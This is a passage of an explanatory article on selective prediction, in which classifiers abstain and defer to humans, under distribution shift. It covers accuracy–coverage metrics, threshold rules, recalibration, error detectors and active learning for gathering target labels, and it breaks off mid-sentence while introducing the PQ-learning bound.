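# Selective prediction under distribution shift, and active learning as a source of its human labels

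## What are selective prediction, distribution shift and active learning?

Selective prediction, also called selective classification or classification with a reject option, lets a machine-learning model decline to answer. An ordinary classifier labels every case it receives, including those it will probably get wrong. A selective predictor answers where it is confident and abstains elsewhere. The cases it abstains on usually go to a person, such as a pathologist who looks at the slide or a clerk who reads the messy form. The idea dates from the 1950s, when engineers were working on machines that read characters. It matters most in fields such as medical diagnosis, where a wrong answer can be far worse than having someone take a second look.

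Selective prediction works only if a model's confidence is a good guide to whether it is correct, and the model learns its confidence from its training data. Distribution shift is a difference between those data (the source data) and the data the model meets in use (the target data). It can happen when a hospital buys a new scanner or an epidemic starts. After such a change, the model may answer cases it should have declined, or decline nearly all of them.

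One remedy is to have people label some of the new cases and update the model with their answers. In active learning, the algorithm chooses which cases people label, so that a small number of labels improves the model more than the same number of randomly chosen ones would. *ASPEST* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) combined selective prediction and active learning under the name active selective prediction. Actively chosen labels from the target data improve both the model's answers and its decisions about when to abstain.

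### Classifier, score and threshold

A selective classifier has three parts. The classifier f takes an input x and returns a label f(x). The confidence score g takes the same input and returns a number g(x), which should be higher when f(x) is more likely to be right. The threshold τ is a cut-off on that number: if g(x) ≥ τ the model outputs f(x), and if g(x) < τ it abstains. Two fractions describe the result on a set of n cases with true labels y:

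coverage(τ) = (number of cases with g(x) ≥ τ) ÷ n

selective accuracy(τ) = (number of cases with g(x) ≥ τ and f(x) = y) ÷ (number of cases with g(x) ≥ τ)

Many papers instead report selective risk, which is one minus selective accuracy when predictions are scored only as right or wrong. People may have labelled some of the target cases for training. Chen and colleagues leave these out of both fractions, so the model gets no credit for them.

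The formula for coverage does not include the true label y, so we can compute coverage on new data without human labels. Selective accuracy does need labels, and much of the difficulty with distribution shift comes from this difference.

The simplest confidence score is the softmax confidence. The last layer of a neural network produces one raw number per class. The softmax function takes the exponential of each number and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive values that sum to 1. Raw outputs of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model answers with the first class, and its softmax confidence is the largest value, 0.67. A confidence of 0.67 doesn't necessarily mean that the model is right 67% of the time on such inputs. Doubling the raw outputs to 4, 2 and 0, for example, raises the confidence to 0.87 without changing the answer.

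This matters less for selective prediction because, as *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) points out, the score only has to rank the cases correctly, and the threshold can sit anywhere on the scale. The paper tested this on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that was 93.5% accurate when it classified every image. With a threshold set on about 5,000 labelled images to keep the error to at most 1%, the network classified 78.6% of a separate test set of similar size and got 0.92% of those images wrong. On ImageNet, a much harder benchmark, softmax confidence gave an error of 10% at 60% coverage. The error was over 20% with a score that takes more computation, because it runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. Softmax confidence remains the standard baseline,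 for instance in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026).

All of those test images came from the same source as the images used to set the threshold. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to abstain. A case may be ambiguous, because the classes overlap where it lies, or novel, because it is unlike anything in the training data. Distribution shift produces many novel cases. A classifier that has learned only to separate the classes provides information about ambiguity but generally very little about novelty.

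### Ten predictions, worked through

Suppose a model classifies ten images whose correct labels are known. The table lists its predictions from most to least confident. The last two columns give the coverage and selective accuracy if the model answers every image down to and including each row.

| Rank | g(x) | Answer | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 100% |
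| 2 | 0.97 | right | 20% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.94 | right | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.91 | wrong | 40% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.86 | right | 50% | 80% |
| 6 | 0.81 | right | 60% | 83.3% |
| 7 | 0.74 | right | 70% | 85.7% |
| 8 | 0.66 | wrong | 80% | 75% |
| 9 | 0.58 | right | 90% | 77.8% |
| 10 | 0.43 | wrong | 100% | 70% |

With τ = 0.93, the model answers three images and gets them all right, so coverage is 30% and selective accuracy is 100%. Lowering τ to 0.90 adds a fourth image, which the model gets wrong with high confidence, so coverage rises to 40% and selective accuracy falls to 75%. At τ = 0.70, the model answers seven images, six of them correctly, for 70% coverage and 85.7% selective accuracy. A stricter threshold therefore does not always improve selective accuracy. Raising τ from 0.70 to 0.90 lowers it by more than ten points, because the model had correctly answered all three of the additional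 images sent to a person.

The accuracy–coverage curve shows coverage on the horizontal axis and selective accuracy on the vertical axis. In this example, accuracy stays at 100% up to 30% coverage, drops to 75%, climbs back to 85.7% at 70% coverage, drops again, recovers slightly and ends at 70%, the model's accuracy when it never abstains. With thousands of cases, the curve is mostly smooth and slopes down from left to right if the score is any good.

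The area under this curve, AUACC, summarises all the thresholds in one number. The usual way to compute it is the trapezoidal rule: join the points with straight lines and add up the strips beneath, each 0.1 wide here and as high as the average of the accuracies at its two edges. Chen and colleagues count accuracy at zero coverage as 1, which gives

0.1 × [(1 + 0.700)/2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.750 + 0.800 + 0.833 + 0.857 + 0.750 + 0.778] = 0.862.

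If the same three mistakes had ranked last, the area would have been 0.950, the highest possible for this classifier at 70% accuracy.

Published areas are not always comparable, because papers treat the start of the curve differently. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) defines accuracy at zero coverage as 0. Starting the curve from that point would lower the area in the ten-image example to 0.812. The Pap smear study integrates from a coverage of 1/n and divides by the width of the range. It plots error rather than accuracy, but applying the same method to accuracy in the example gives 0.846. These differences shrink as n grows and hardly matter on large test sets.

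A more serious complaint is that the area puts far too much weight on a few high-confidence errors. A mistake lowers selective accuracy at every coverage from its own rank onwards, and lowers it most where the model has answered few cases. In the example, the mistake at rank 4 takes 0.105 off the area, the one at rank 8 takes off 0.029, and the one at rank 10 takes off 0.005. A mistake at rank 1 would have taken off 0.288. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) make this complaint in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. They prefer to divide the number of accepted errors by all n cases rather than by the answered ones, and to average that figure over coverage. When they re-scored 13 confidence scores on six datasets this way, the ranking of methods changed substantially on five.

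AUACC also favours models that are already accurate without abstention, as Rabanser and Papernot note. So when AUACC rises after an update, the classifier, the ranking, or both may have improved. Selective accuracy at a stated coverage is easier to interpret, and it is worth checking ordinary accuracy alongside it.

### Where to put the threshold

In *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, Chow (1957) set out when a model should answer by comparing the penalties for errors and abstentions. Suppose a wrong answer has a penalty of 1, a right answer 0, and an abstention c. If the model's best label has probability p of being right, answering has an expected penalty of 1 − p. Chow's rule is to answer only when this is less than c, or p > 1 − c. If a mistake costs $50 and a human review costs $5, then c = 0.1 and the model should answer only when it is more than 90%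 likely to be right. With two classes, abstaining can help only if c is below 0.5, because the best label is always at least 50% likely to be right.

If we apply the rule to the ten images, using softmax confidence as p, the model answers four and defers six. The six reviews and one mistake cost $80. Sending all ten images to a person would have cost $50, and a threshold of 0.93 would have cost $35. Ten images are far too few to conclude that the model is bad, and one unlucky case could explain the result. But the rule is optimal only if p is the true probability, and a network only estimates it. Hendrickx and colleagues consider Chow's rule inappropriate when the probabilities are estimated from data, and prefer a threshold derived from the model's measured error rates and the costs.

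Costs are often hard to name in the first place. Geifman and El-Yaniv ask the reader to imagine setting the price of a disengaged autopilot against the price of a crash. The alternative is to fix one of the two fractions and optimise the other:

- With a target accuracy, the threshold is the one that gives the highest coverage while selective accuracy stays at or above the target. In the example a target of 85% allows 70% coverage, and a target of 90% allows only 30%.
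- With a target coverage, the threshold is the one that gives the highest selective accuracy while the model still answers at least the required share. If the model must answer at least half the images, the best choice is to answer seven of them, at 85.7%.

*Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) points out that a target coverage is useful when the bottleneck is how fast people can work through the deferred cases. If the predictions have to meet a set standard, a target accuracy is suitable.

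Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that all three formulations lead to the same kind of strategy and differ only in how they set its cut-off for expected loss. The strategy picks the most probable label for each case (or, if some mistakes are worse than others, the label with the lowest expected loss). It answers when the expected loss is below the cut-off, abstains when it is above, and chooses between the two at random, with a suitable probability, when it is exactly at the cut-off.

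That difference matters once the data shift. With a fixed cost c, the threshold stays at τ = 1 − c as long as the probabilities remain accurate. Setting τ for a target coverage requires new cases but no labels. For example, the model answers half of the new cases if τ is their median score. Checking a target accuracy requires labels for the new data.

### Three ways the data can change

The joint distribution of inputs and labels, p(x, y), can be factored as p(x)·p(y|x) or as p(y)·p(x|y). In each standard kind of distribution shift, one factor changes while the other factor in that product stays fixed.

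In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the relation between input and label, p(y|x), does not. Chen and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and tested it on SVHN, which consists of house numbers cropped from street photographs. An image of a 3 has the same label in both datasets, but the pixels look quite different. Accuracy fell from 99.40% on MNIST to 24.68% on SVHN. This is an extreme case, chosen as a benchmark. The same study includes a milder shift in satellite images, with training images from 2002–2013 and test images from 2016–2018.

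Label shift is a change in how common each label is, p(y), while the cases within each label look the same as before, so p(x|y) is fixed. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) gives the example of a dengue outbreak, in which more patients have dengue but the disease produces the same fever and blood counts as before. Suppose a set of symptoms is ten times as likely in a patient with dengue as in one without. If 5% of patients have dengue, a patient with these symptoms has it with probability 34%, and the best answer is "not dengue". If an outbreak raises the share to 30%, the probability rises to 81%. A model trained before the outbreak will still answer "not dengue" for these symptoms, with the same confidence as before.

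The third possibility is a change in the labelling rule, which many authors call concept drift or concept shift. Here p(y|x) changes, while the inputs may stay the same. In November 2017 two American medical bodies lowered the definition of high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. According to the American Heart Association (2017), this raised the share of US adults with the condition from 32% to 46%, though nobody's blood pressure had changed. A classifier that reproduced the old definition perfectly would have misclassified 14 in every 100 adults under the new one. Its errors would have been unevenly distributed, since the American College of Cardiology's *New ACC/AHA High Blood Pressure Guidelines Lower Definition of Hypertension* (2017) reported that cases were expected to triple among men under 45. Because the inputs look the same as before, unlabelled data cannot reveal a change like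 this, and someone has to supply labels under the new rule.

Real shifts usually mix these types. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a hazy pattern in a chest X-ray, which radiologists might attribute to COVID-19 after 2020 but would earlier have labelled bacterial pneumonia. The labelling rule changes in this example, but a pandemic also changes which patients get X-rays and how many of them are ill.

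### The active-learning loop

In pool-based active learning, the most common form, the algorithm can request a label for any case in a pool of unlabelled cases. In the stream-based form, cases arrive one at a time, and the algorithm must decide immediately whether to request each label. Under distribution shift, the pool is the target data, and active learning starts from the model trained on source data.

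At the start of each round, an acquisition function scores every case in the pool by how useful its label would be. The simplest function gives the highest scores to the cases on which the model is least confident. People label the top-scoring batch, and the algorithm retrains the model on all the target labels gathered so far, often mixed with source data to keep the model from overfitting the few new examples or losing what it learned earlier. The labelled cases leave the pool, and the next round uses the updated model to score the rest. The loop ends when it has used its budget of M training labels. Chen and colleagues use ten rounds by default, so a budget of 500 means ten batches of 50.

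Labeling in rounds takes longer than labeling in one batch, because people and the model have to wait for each other. But the first 50 labels may resolve an uncertainty that would have taken up many more labels in a single batch of 500.

Ordinary active learning stops there, and the improved model answers every input. In active selective prediction, the new labels also have to improve g. If g is the softmax confidence, every update to f also changes g and can make it worse, because a model fine-tuned on a few examples can become more confident in its mistakes.

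### Three uses of a human label

A person does much the same work to label any target case, but the uses of the label depend on how the case was selected.

Training labels come from the active-learning loop and are used to update the model. Validation labels are collected on cases drawn at random with known probabilities, and are used to measure the model's accuracy and set the threshold. A deferral is a case on which the model abstains and a person decides instead.

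Using one kind of label in place of another can save money but give misleading results, as the ten images show. An active learning loop that requested labels for the three least confident images would collect ranks 8 to 10, where the model is right once in three. Estimating the model's accuracy from those labels would give 33%, when the true figure is 70%. With τ = 0.70, the model defers on the same three images, so their labels give no information about the seven it answered, including the confident mistake at rank 4. Only a random sample that includes images above the threshold can find that mistake. Using deferred cases for training, once a person has decided them, is safer. But a validation label that is used to train the model can no longer provide an unbiased check on it.

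Precise validation also takes many labels, because random error shrinks only with the square root of their number. If the true selective accuracy is 90%, a random sample of 100 answered cases estimates it with a standard error of 3 percentage points, and reducing that to 1 point takes 900 cases.

Shift increases the need for all three. The model needs new training labels because its source labels no longer represent the cases it receives. It also needs fresh validation labels, because Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee assumes that the labelled sample and the later cases come from the same distribution, so a threshold set on source data has no guarantee on other data. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes labels after deployment as often delayed, costly or entirely unavailable. It cites a review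 in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

Deferrals also rise, at least if the operator keeps the old accuracy requirement. When Chen and colleagues required 90% selective accuracy from the MNIST-trained network on SVHN, softmax confidence gave almost no coverage, so nearly all of the 26,032 house-number images would have gone to a person. If the operator instead keeps the old confidence threshold, deferrals might not rise at all, because an overconfident model keeps answering, and its errors would go unreviewed.

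## Why does a model's confidence stop separating right from wrong answers when the data shift?

Training adjusts a network's raw outputs to separate the classes in the source data, but does little to constrain them for inputs unlike any in that data. A new input can therefore fall deep inside the region the network assigns to one class, where confidence is high, even though the input belongs to another class.

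A medical test with a single reading, x, shows how this happens. Suppose readings are normally distributed, with a mean of −1 in healthy people and +1 in ill people and a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and that the two groups are equally common. The true probability of illness is then 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). If the model has learned exactly this formula, then with τ = 0.95 it answers 33% of cases and gets 98% of those right.

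The laboratory then buys a new instrument that adds 3 to every reading. A typical healthy person now has a reading of 2, so the model wrongly answers "ill" with a confidence of 0.98. Before the change, its confidence in a correct answer for a typical person was 0.88. With the same threshold, coverage rises from 33% to 85%, and selective accuracy falls from 98% to 59%.

The threshold has failed here, but the model's confidence still tends to rank right answers above wrong ones. Ill people now have readings of about 4, so the model is even more confident about them than about the healthy people it gets wrong. Raising τ to 0.9991 would bring selective accuracy back to 91%, at 38% coverage, but someone would have to label new cases to find that value.

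A different fault would ruin the ranking too. If the new instrument reversed the sign of every reading, the model would classify only 16% of people correctly, and its most confident answers would be wrong most often. Selective accuracy at τ = 0.95 would be 2%. Raising the threshold would lower it further, so the laboratory would need a new score or a new classifier.

Confidence can also rank answers poorly when the data are mixed. If half the samples still go through the old instrument, wrong answers from the new one at 0.98 confidence rank above right answers from the old one at 0.88. Confidence still ranks cases usefully within each instrument, but not across the two.

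### The best possible curve

Some of the lost coverage is the classifier's fault, and no confidence score could recover it. To find out how much, suppose the classifier gets a fraction a of all n cases right when it never abstains. A perfect score would rank every right answer above every wrong one. As the threshold falls, the model would answer only cases it gets right until coverage reached a. Every further answer would be wrong. The number of right answers would stay at a × n while the number of answers grew to c × n, so at coverage c:

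best selective accuracy = 1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a

The area under this curve is a(1 − ln a). For a = 0.7 that is 0.950, the same as for the ten images with their three mistakes ranked last. The curve also gives the most coverage that any score can achieve at a target accuracy t. Since a/c must be at least t, coverage can be at most a/t, or 100% if a is at least t.

The digit classifier that Chen and colleagues trained on MNIST could answer every image there and still meet a 90% accuracy target. On the SVHN house numbers, its accuracy a is only 24.68%, so it can answer at most 0.2468 ÷ 0.9 = 27.42% of the images and still meet the target. It gets about 6,425 of the 26,032 images right. With a perfect confidence score, it could answer all of these and about 714 that it gets wrong before selective accuracy fell below 90%.

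Softmax confidence reached coverage of 0.08%, or about 20 images. Averaging five copies of the network, each trained a little further on MNIST with different random choices, raised this only to 0.12%. So the drop in accuracy accounts for about 73 points of lost coverage, and the ranking by confidence accounts for nearly all of the other 27. The ranking may still be useful, because a score that reached 80% accuracy on a fifth of the images but never 90% would also have coverage near zero at this target.

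The table shows the accuracies that Chen and colleagues measured on all eight of their shifts, and the coverage limit at 90% accuracy, calculated from the formula.

| Source → target | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Coverage limit, source | Coverage limit, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → SVHN (digits) | 99.40% | 24.68% | 100% | 27.4% |
| CIFAR-10 → CINIC-10 (small photographs) | 90.46% | 71.05% | 100% | 78.9% |
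| FMoW (satellite images, later years) | 46.25% | 38.01% | 51.4% | 42.2% |
| Amazon Review (star ratings, new reviewers) | 65.39% | 61.40% | 72.7% | 68.2% |
| DomainNet, photographs → clip art | 63.45% | 33.37% | 70.5% | 37.1% |
| DomainNet, photographs → paintings | 63.45% | 26.29% | 70.5% | 29.2% |
| DomainNet, photographs → sketches | 63.45% | 16.00% | 70.5% | 17.8% |
| Otto (product records, outliers) | 80.72% | 66.09% | 89.7% | 73.4% |

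For the sketches, people would have to handle 82% of cases even if the score were perfect, so only a better classifier can help much. For the Amazon reviews, the shift hardly changes this minimum, so if people have to handle many more cases than before, the cause is more likely to be the score or the threshold.

### Where the shortfall comes from

Rabanser and Papernot study the gap between the best possible curve and the actual one. In the example of the ten images, selective accuracy at 40% coverage is 75% when it could have been 100%, a gap of 25 points. At 80% coverage it is 75% when it could have been 87.5%. They prove that, with high probability, the measured gap at any coverage is no larger than the sum of five terms:

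- Label noise: the input doesn't always determine the label, so even the best possible classifier makes some mistakes. The term is that classifier's average chance of error on the accepted cases.
- Model limits: the actual classifier may be too simple to match the best possible one. The term measures how far it falls short on the accepted cases.
- Ranking error: every case has some true probability that the model's answer is right. The term is the average of this probability over the best choice of cases at that coverage, minus its average over the cases that the score actually selects.
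- Sampling error: a gap measured on n test cases differs from the true gap by chance. The term is a constant times √(log(1/δ)/n), where δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails.
- A remainder: this includes distribution shift and training that stopped short of its optimum, as well as smaller effects such as tied scores.

The best possible curve ignores label noise, so even a perfect ranking may not be able to reach it. Suppose every case is equally ambiguous and the best answer is right 70% of the time. Selective accuracy will then be about 70% at every coverage, however good the score is. The best possible curve is still at 100% up to 70% coverage, which is 30 points higher.

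The five terms give only an upper limit on the gap, so they can't be used to show that, for example, 40% of it is due to ranking. They also overlap. A better classifier usually has better softmax confidence, which also reduces the ranking error. Distribution shift is part of the remainder, but it can also worsen the ranking, which has its own term.

To see how shift affects the gap, Rabanser and Papernot trained classifiers on "two moons", an artificial dataset of points in two interlocking crescents, and then slanted the test points, rotated them by 30 degrees or moved them sideways. They also used CIFAR-10C, which consists of the CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. For a natural shift they used Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for cancer detection whose test images come from a different hospital system.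 The actual curve fell further below the best possible one as the shifts became more severe.

That result is weaker evidence of worse ranking than it seems. The area between the two curves can grow under shift just because the classifier makes more mistakes, even if the score ranks answers as well as before. At 95% accuracy there are few mistakes to misrank, so even a random ranking leaves an area of only 0.049. At 70% accuracy, a random ranking leaves 0.250.

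### What recalibration can change

The obvious fix for overconfidence is to lower the confidence values until they match the actual accuracy. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides all the raw outputs by one number T before the softmax. With T above 1, every confidence value falls. The table shows five cases from an imaginary two-class model, before and after scaling with T = 2.

| Rank | Confidence before | Confidence after | Answer | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
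|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 | right | 20% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.81 | right | 40% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.75 | wrong | 60% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | right | 80% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.55 | wrong | 100% | 60% |

The model is right in 60% of the cases. Scaling lowers its average confidence from 85% to 74%, which makes it less overconfident. But scaling doesn't change the order of the cases, and the last two columns depend only on that order. The confident mistake at rank 3 still comes before the right answer at rank 4. The same holds for any monotone recalibration, meaning one that never puts a lower score above a higher one, as long as it creates no ties.

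Recalibration does change how many cases pass a given threshold. With τ = 0.85, the model answers three of these cases before scaling and only one afterwards. This matters to anyone who uses Chow's rule, which treats confidence as a true probability. But recalibration doesn't help someone who only wants the highest accuracy at 40% coverage.

With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change the order of inputs ranked by confidence, because softmax confidence depends on the outputs for all classes, not only the top two. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, one input has raw outputs of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. At a temperature of T = 1, their confidences are 0.576 and 0.512, so the model would answer the first input before the second. At T = 3, they are 0.411 and 0.428, which reverses the order. Rabanser and Papernot expect such swaps to be rare.

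Rabanser and Papernot's experiments support this. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling made three different networks much better calibrated but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five independently trained networks reduced the gap most, and this method can change a case's rank according to how far the networks' predictions agree. Earlier studies had disagreed on whether calibration helps or harms selective prediction, which Rabanser and Papernot attribute to the type of calibration. Methods that put scores into a few bins can do harm because they give every case in a bin the same score.

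### Training a separate error detector

A second model can learn to rank a classifier's answers when the classifier's own confidence ranks them badly. Rabanser and Papernot trained a small network to predict a classifier's mistakes from the classifier's internal features. On CIFAR-100, the network predicted them considerably better than softmax confidence did, so the features contained information about mistakes that the confidence left out. The network improved very little on the confidence of an averaged group of classifiers. These tests involved no distribution shift.

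Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) had already tried an error detector on shifted data in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They trained BERT, an early language model, on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, to pick out the words in a passage that answered each question. The model got 81% of SQuAD questions right, but only between 18% and 48% on five other sets of questions, which included trivia and questions about news articles. Each test mixed 4,000 SQuAD questions with 4,000 from one of the other sets.

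The detector was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. It had seven inputs: the five highest softmax probabilities, the length of the passage and the length of the answer. It was trained on 1,600 questions from SQuAD and 1,600 from one of the five other datasets, always a different one from the dataset used in the test. The table averages the results over all 20 pairings of training and test datasets.

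| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Softmax confidence, with the other set added to the model's own training | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Error detector trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Error detector trained on SQuAD and the other set | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Best possible with the original model | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Most of the gain came from adding a detector. Replacing half of its SQuAD examples with questions from another dataset added 2.4 points of coverage at 80% accuracy.

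The second set probably helped because the model's accuracy at a given confidence differed between datasets. When softmax confidence was 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD questions and about 45% of the time on the others. A detector trained only on SQuAD can't learn about this difference, but with a second set it can learn that the relation varies and which features go with less reliable confidence. Passage length seems to have been one such feature, since it differs greatly between the sets and removing it cut coverage from 56.1% to 51.7%.

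Kamath and colleagues also varied the mix of test questions. When all the questions came from SQuAD, or all from another set, the detector had almost no advantage over softmax confidence. The problem was in comparing scores across sources. The detector's benefit also depended on which other data it was trained on. It gained most when it was trained on one of two sets that used snippets from web pages and tested on the other. Training on other sets didn't help much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

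These results are now mostly of historical interest, because language models have improved so much. The scoring was also too strict. When Kamath and colleagues inspected 100 confident answers marked wrong on one pair of datasets, 62% were acceptable alternatives or differed only in where the answer began or ended. But one side result is directly relevant to active selective prediction. When they had labelled examples from the same dataset they were testing on, retraining the question-answering model with them worked better than training a detector.

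### Scores designed for shift

*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) proposes the margin as an improvement on softmax confidence. The margin is the highest raw output minus the second highest, and it needs no target labels. Multiplying all the raw outputs by the same positive number can change how softmax confidence ranks the inputs, but not how the margin ranks them. In the example with three classes, the margins are 1 and 0.1, so the first input ranks higher at every temperature. As the raw outputs grow, the ranking by softmax confidence approaches the ranking by margin.

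The method needs only a trained classifier and its outputs, but it works best when mistakes lie close to the boundaries between classes. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with four clusters of points in a plane. When they moved each point by a random amount of up to 0.5 in each direction, most mistakes were still near a boundary, and a margin score still performed best. With movements of up to 2, the clusters mixed thoroughly and the margin score lost its advantage at high coverage. Liang and colleagues argue that nobody would deploy such a poor classifier. That is fair if the operator knows how poor it is, but an operator without target labels may not know.

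They also tested an image classifier on a mixture of ordinary images and images of things outside its classes, for which any answer it gave was wrong. Under most scores, including softmax confidence, the error rate on the most confident answers was almost as high as on the whole test set. This did not happen when the margin was used as the score.

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, start from the question of what the ideal score would be. Let p_c(x) be the probability density of the inputs that the classifier gets right, and p_w(x) the density of those it gets wrong. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, the best rule is to accept the inputs with the highest ratio p_c(x)/p_w(x). Among all rules that reject the same share of right answers, this one accepts the fewest wrong ones. Bayes' rule shows why:

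P(right | x) ÷ P(wrong | x) = [a ÷ (1 − a)] × [p_c(x) ÷ p_w(x)]

The factor a ÷ (1 − a) is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by the ratio gives the same order as ranking them by the true probability of being right.

Nobody knows the two densities, so every practical score relies on an assumption instead. Softmax confidence gives the ideal ranking if it equals the true probability of being right for each input. The margin does too if nearly all the probability also belongs to the top two classes. Heng and Soh add two scores that compare a new input with labelled training examples in the network's feature space. One measures the input's distance from the centres of the rightly and wrongly classified examples, and is ideal if each group follows a Gaussian distribution. The other compares the input's distances to the nearest examples in each group. It assumes no particular distribution,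 but the proof that it is ideal requires the number of examples to grow without limit.

They tested the scores on ImageNet and altered versions of it, such as sketches and artificially damaged images. The classifiers were CLIP, which matches images to text descriptions, and EVA, a conventional classifier. They also tested a small language model on Amazon reviews. In the table, 0 means the best possible ranking and 1 means no better than random. The last column gives the best combination of a distance score with the margin or softmax confidence.

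| Model and test data | Softmax confidence | Margin | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet only | 0.542 | 0.246 | 0.187 |
| CLIP, average over ImageNet and six altered versions | 0.387 | 0.200 | 0.163 |
| EVA, ImageNet only | 0.256 | 0.161 | 0.155 |
| EVA, average over ImageNet and three altered versions | 0.264 | 0.172 | 0.157 |
| Amazon reviews, familiar reviewers | 0.368 | 0.376 | 0.354 |
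| Amazon reviews, with new reviewers | 0.401 | 0.410 | 0.387 |

On images, the margin alone provides most of the improvement and requires no extra computation. On reviews, it was slightly worse than softmax confidence, and even the best combination helped little. The last column also somewhat overstates the improvement, because a different combination worked best for each model.

The gains are about as large without shift as with it, so these seem to be better scores in general rather than remedies for shift in particular. Shift also doesn't always make the ranking worse by this measure. EVA's softmax confidence worsened from 0.256 on ImageNet alone to 0.319 when sketches were added, but improved to 0.215 when damaged images were added. All the altered test sets include the original images, so a score does better if it separates easy originals from hard altered images. The results are therefore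 weaker evidence about a target dataset in which everything has changed.

The distance scores also need labels, though only from the source data. For CLIP, the combination of nearest neighbours and margin scored 0.187 with all the labelled ImageNet examples and 0.200 with a tenth of them. With about one example per class, it scored 0.245, the same as the margin alone.

A score can also measure the wrong kind of uncertainty. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) studied film recommendations with a confidence score based on how many past observations the system had. The score worked when the problem was a lack of data. When tastes had changed over time, selective accuracy did not rise steadily with the threshold, and the score did no better than abstaining at random. Old ratings are weak evidence of new tastes, even when there are many of them. This result comes from a single split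 of one dataset. Scores that measured recent activity, or disagreement between several models, did somewhat better.

None of these scores would have flagged the mistakes caused by the new instrument. With two classes, the margin ranks cases exactly as softmax confidence does. A comparison with source examples would support the wrong answer, because a healthy person's new reading of 2 falls among source readings from ill people whom the model classified correctly. The source data don't show that a reading of 2 now often belongs to a healthy person, so that information has to come from elsewhere, such as a few labelled cases from the new data.

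### Which measure should decide?

Researchers disagree about how to summarise a ranking, and the choice can determine which model scores best. AUACC favours accurate classifiers. Subtracting it from the area under the best possible curve removes part of that advantage, but critics cited by Rabanser and Papernot object that the best possible curve is too loose a benchmark when the classifier is poor.

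Some of these critics recommend AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC measures only ranking, so a model can improve its AUROC while its selective accuracy gets worse. Traub and colleagues prefer AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve, which divides accepted mistakes by all n cases. Lower values of AUGRC are better.

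Suppose model A classified the ten images and made mistakes at ranks 4, 8 and 10. Models B and C each made one mistake on the same images, B at rank 5 and C at rank 2.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | AUACC (higher is better) | AUROC (higher is better) | AUGRC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.862 | 0.762 | 0.095 |
| B | 90% | 0.920 | 0.444 | 0.055 |
| C | 90% | 0.812 | 0.111 | 0.085 |

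AUACC ranks the models B, A, C, while AUROC ranks them A, B, C and AUGRC ranks them B, C, A. Model A has by far the best AUROC, although it makes three times as many mistakes as either of the others. Model C is last under AUACC because of one confident mistake.

AUROC alone is a poor guide for choosing a model to deploy, since users care about how many mistakes get through. It is more useful for diagnosing what a shift has damaged. If accuracy has fallen but AUROC has held up, the classifier needs fixing more than the confidence score does. However, all three measures summarise performance across every possible threshold, so an operator cannot use them to check whether the current threshold still delivers the accuracy it was set for.

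## What can abstention guarantee without any labels from the new data?

A learner without any target labels can limit its mistakes on the target data if it is allowed to abstain as often as the shift requires. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Beyond Perturbations* for source and target data that differ in any way, provided that the true labelling rule is the same for both and belongs to a class of rules known in advance.

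They call the framework PQ learning, after the source distribution P and the target distribution Q. The learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled examples from Q. It returns a classifier and a set of inputs that the classifier will answer. For a chosen tolerance ε, two conditions must hold with high probability:

- Error on Q: the classifier answers wrongly on at most a share ε of target cases.
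- Rejection on P: the classifier abstains on at most a share ε of source cases.

The error is a share of all target cases, including those on which the classifier abstains. With ε = 1%, up to 2% of the answers can be wrong at 50% coverage, and up to half can be wrong at 2% coverage. The guarantee therefore limits the number of unreviewed mistakes but only weakly limits selective accuracy when coverage is low.

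The guarantee limits abstention on the source data, even though the target cases are the ones that matter, because P and Q may have nothing in common. The source labels may then be no help with the target cases, and no learner can ensure both few errors and few abstentions on them. Limiting abstention on P at least rules out the useless solution of always abstaining.

It also limits rejection on Q indirectly, through the statistical distance between P and Q. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The bound is:

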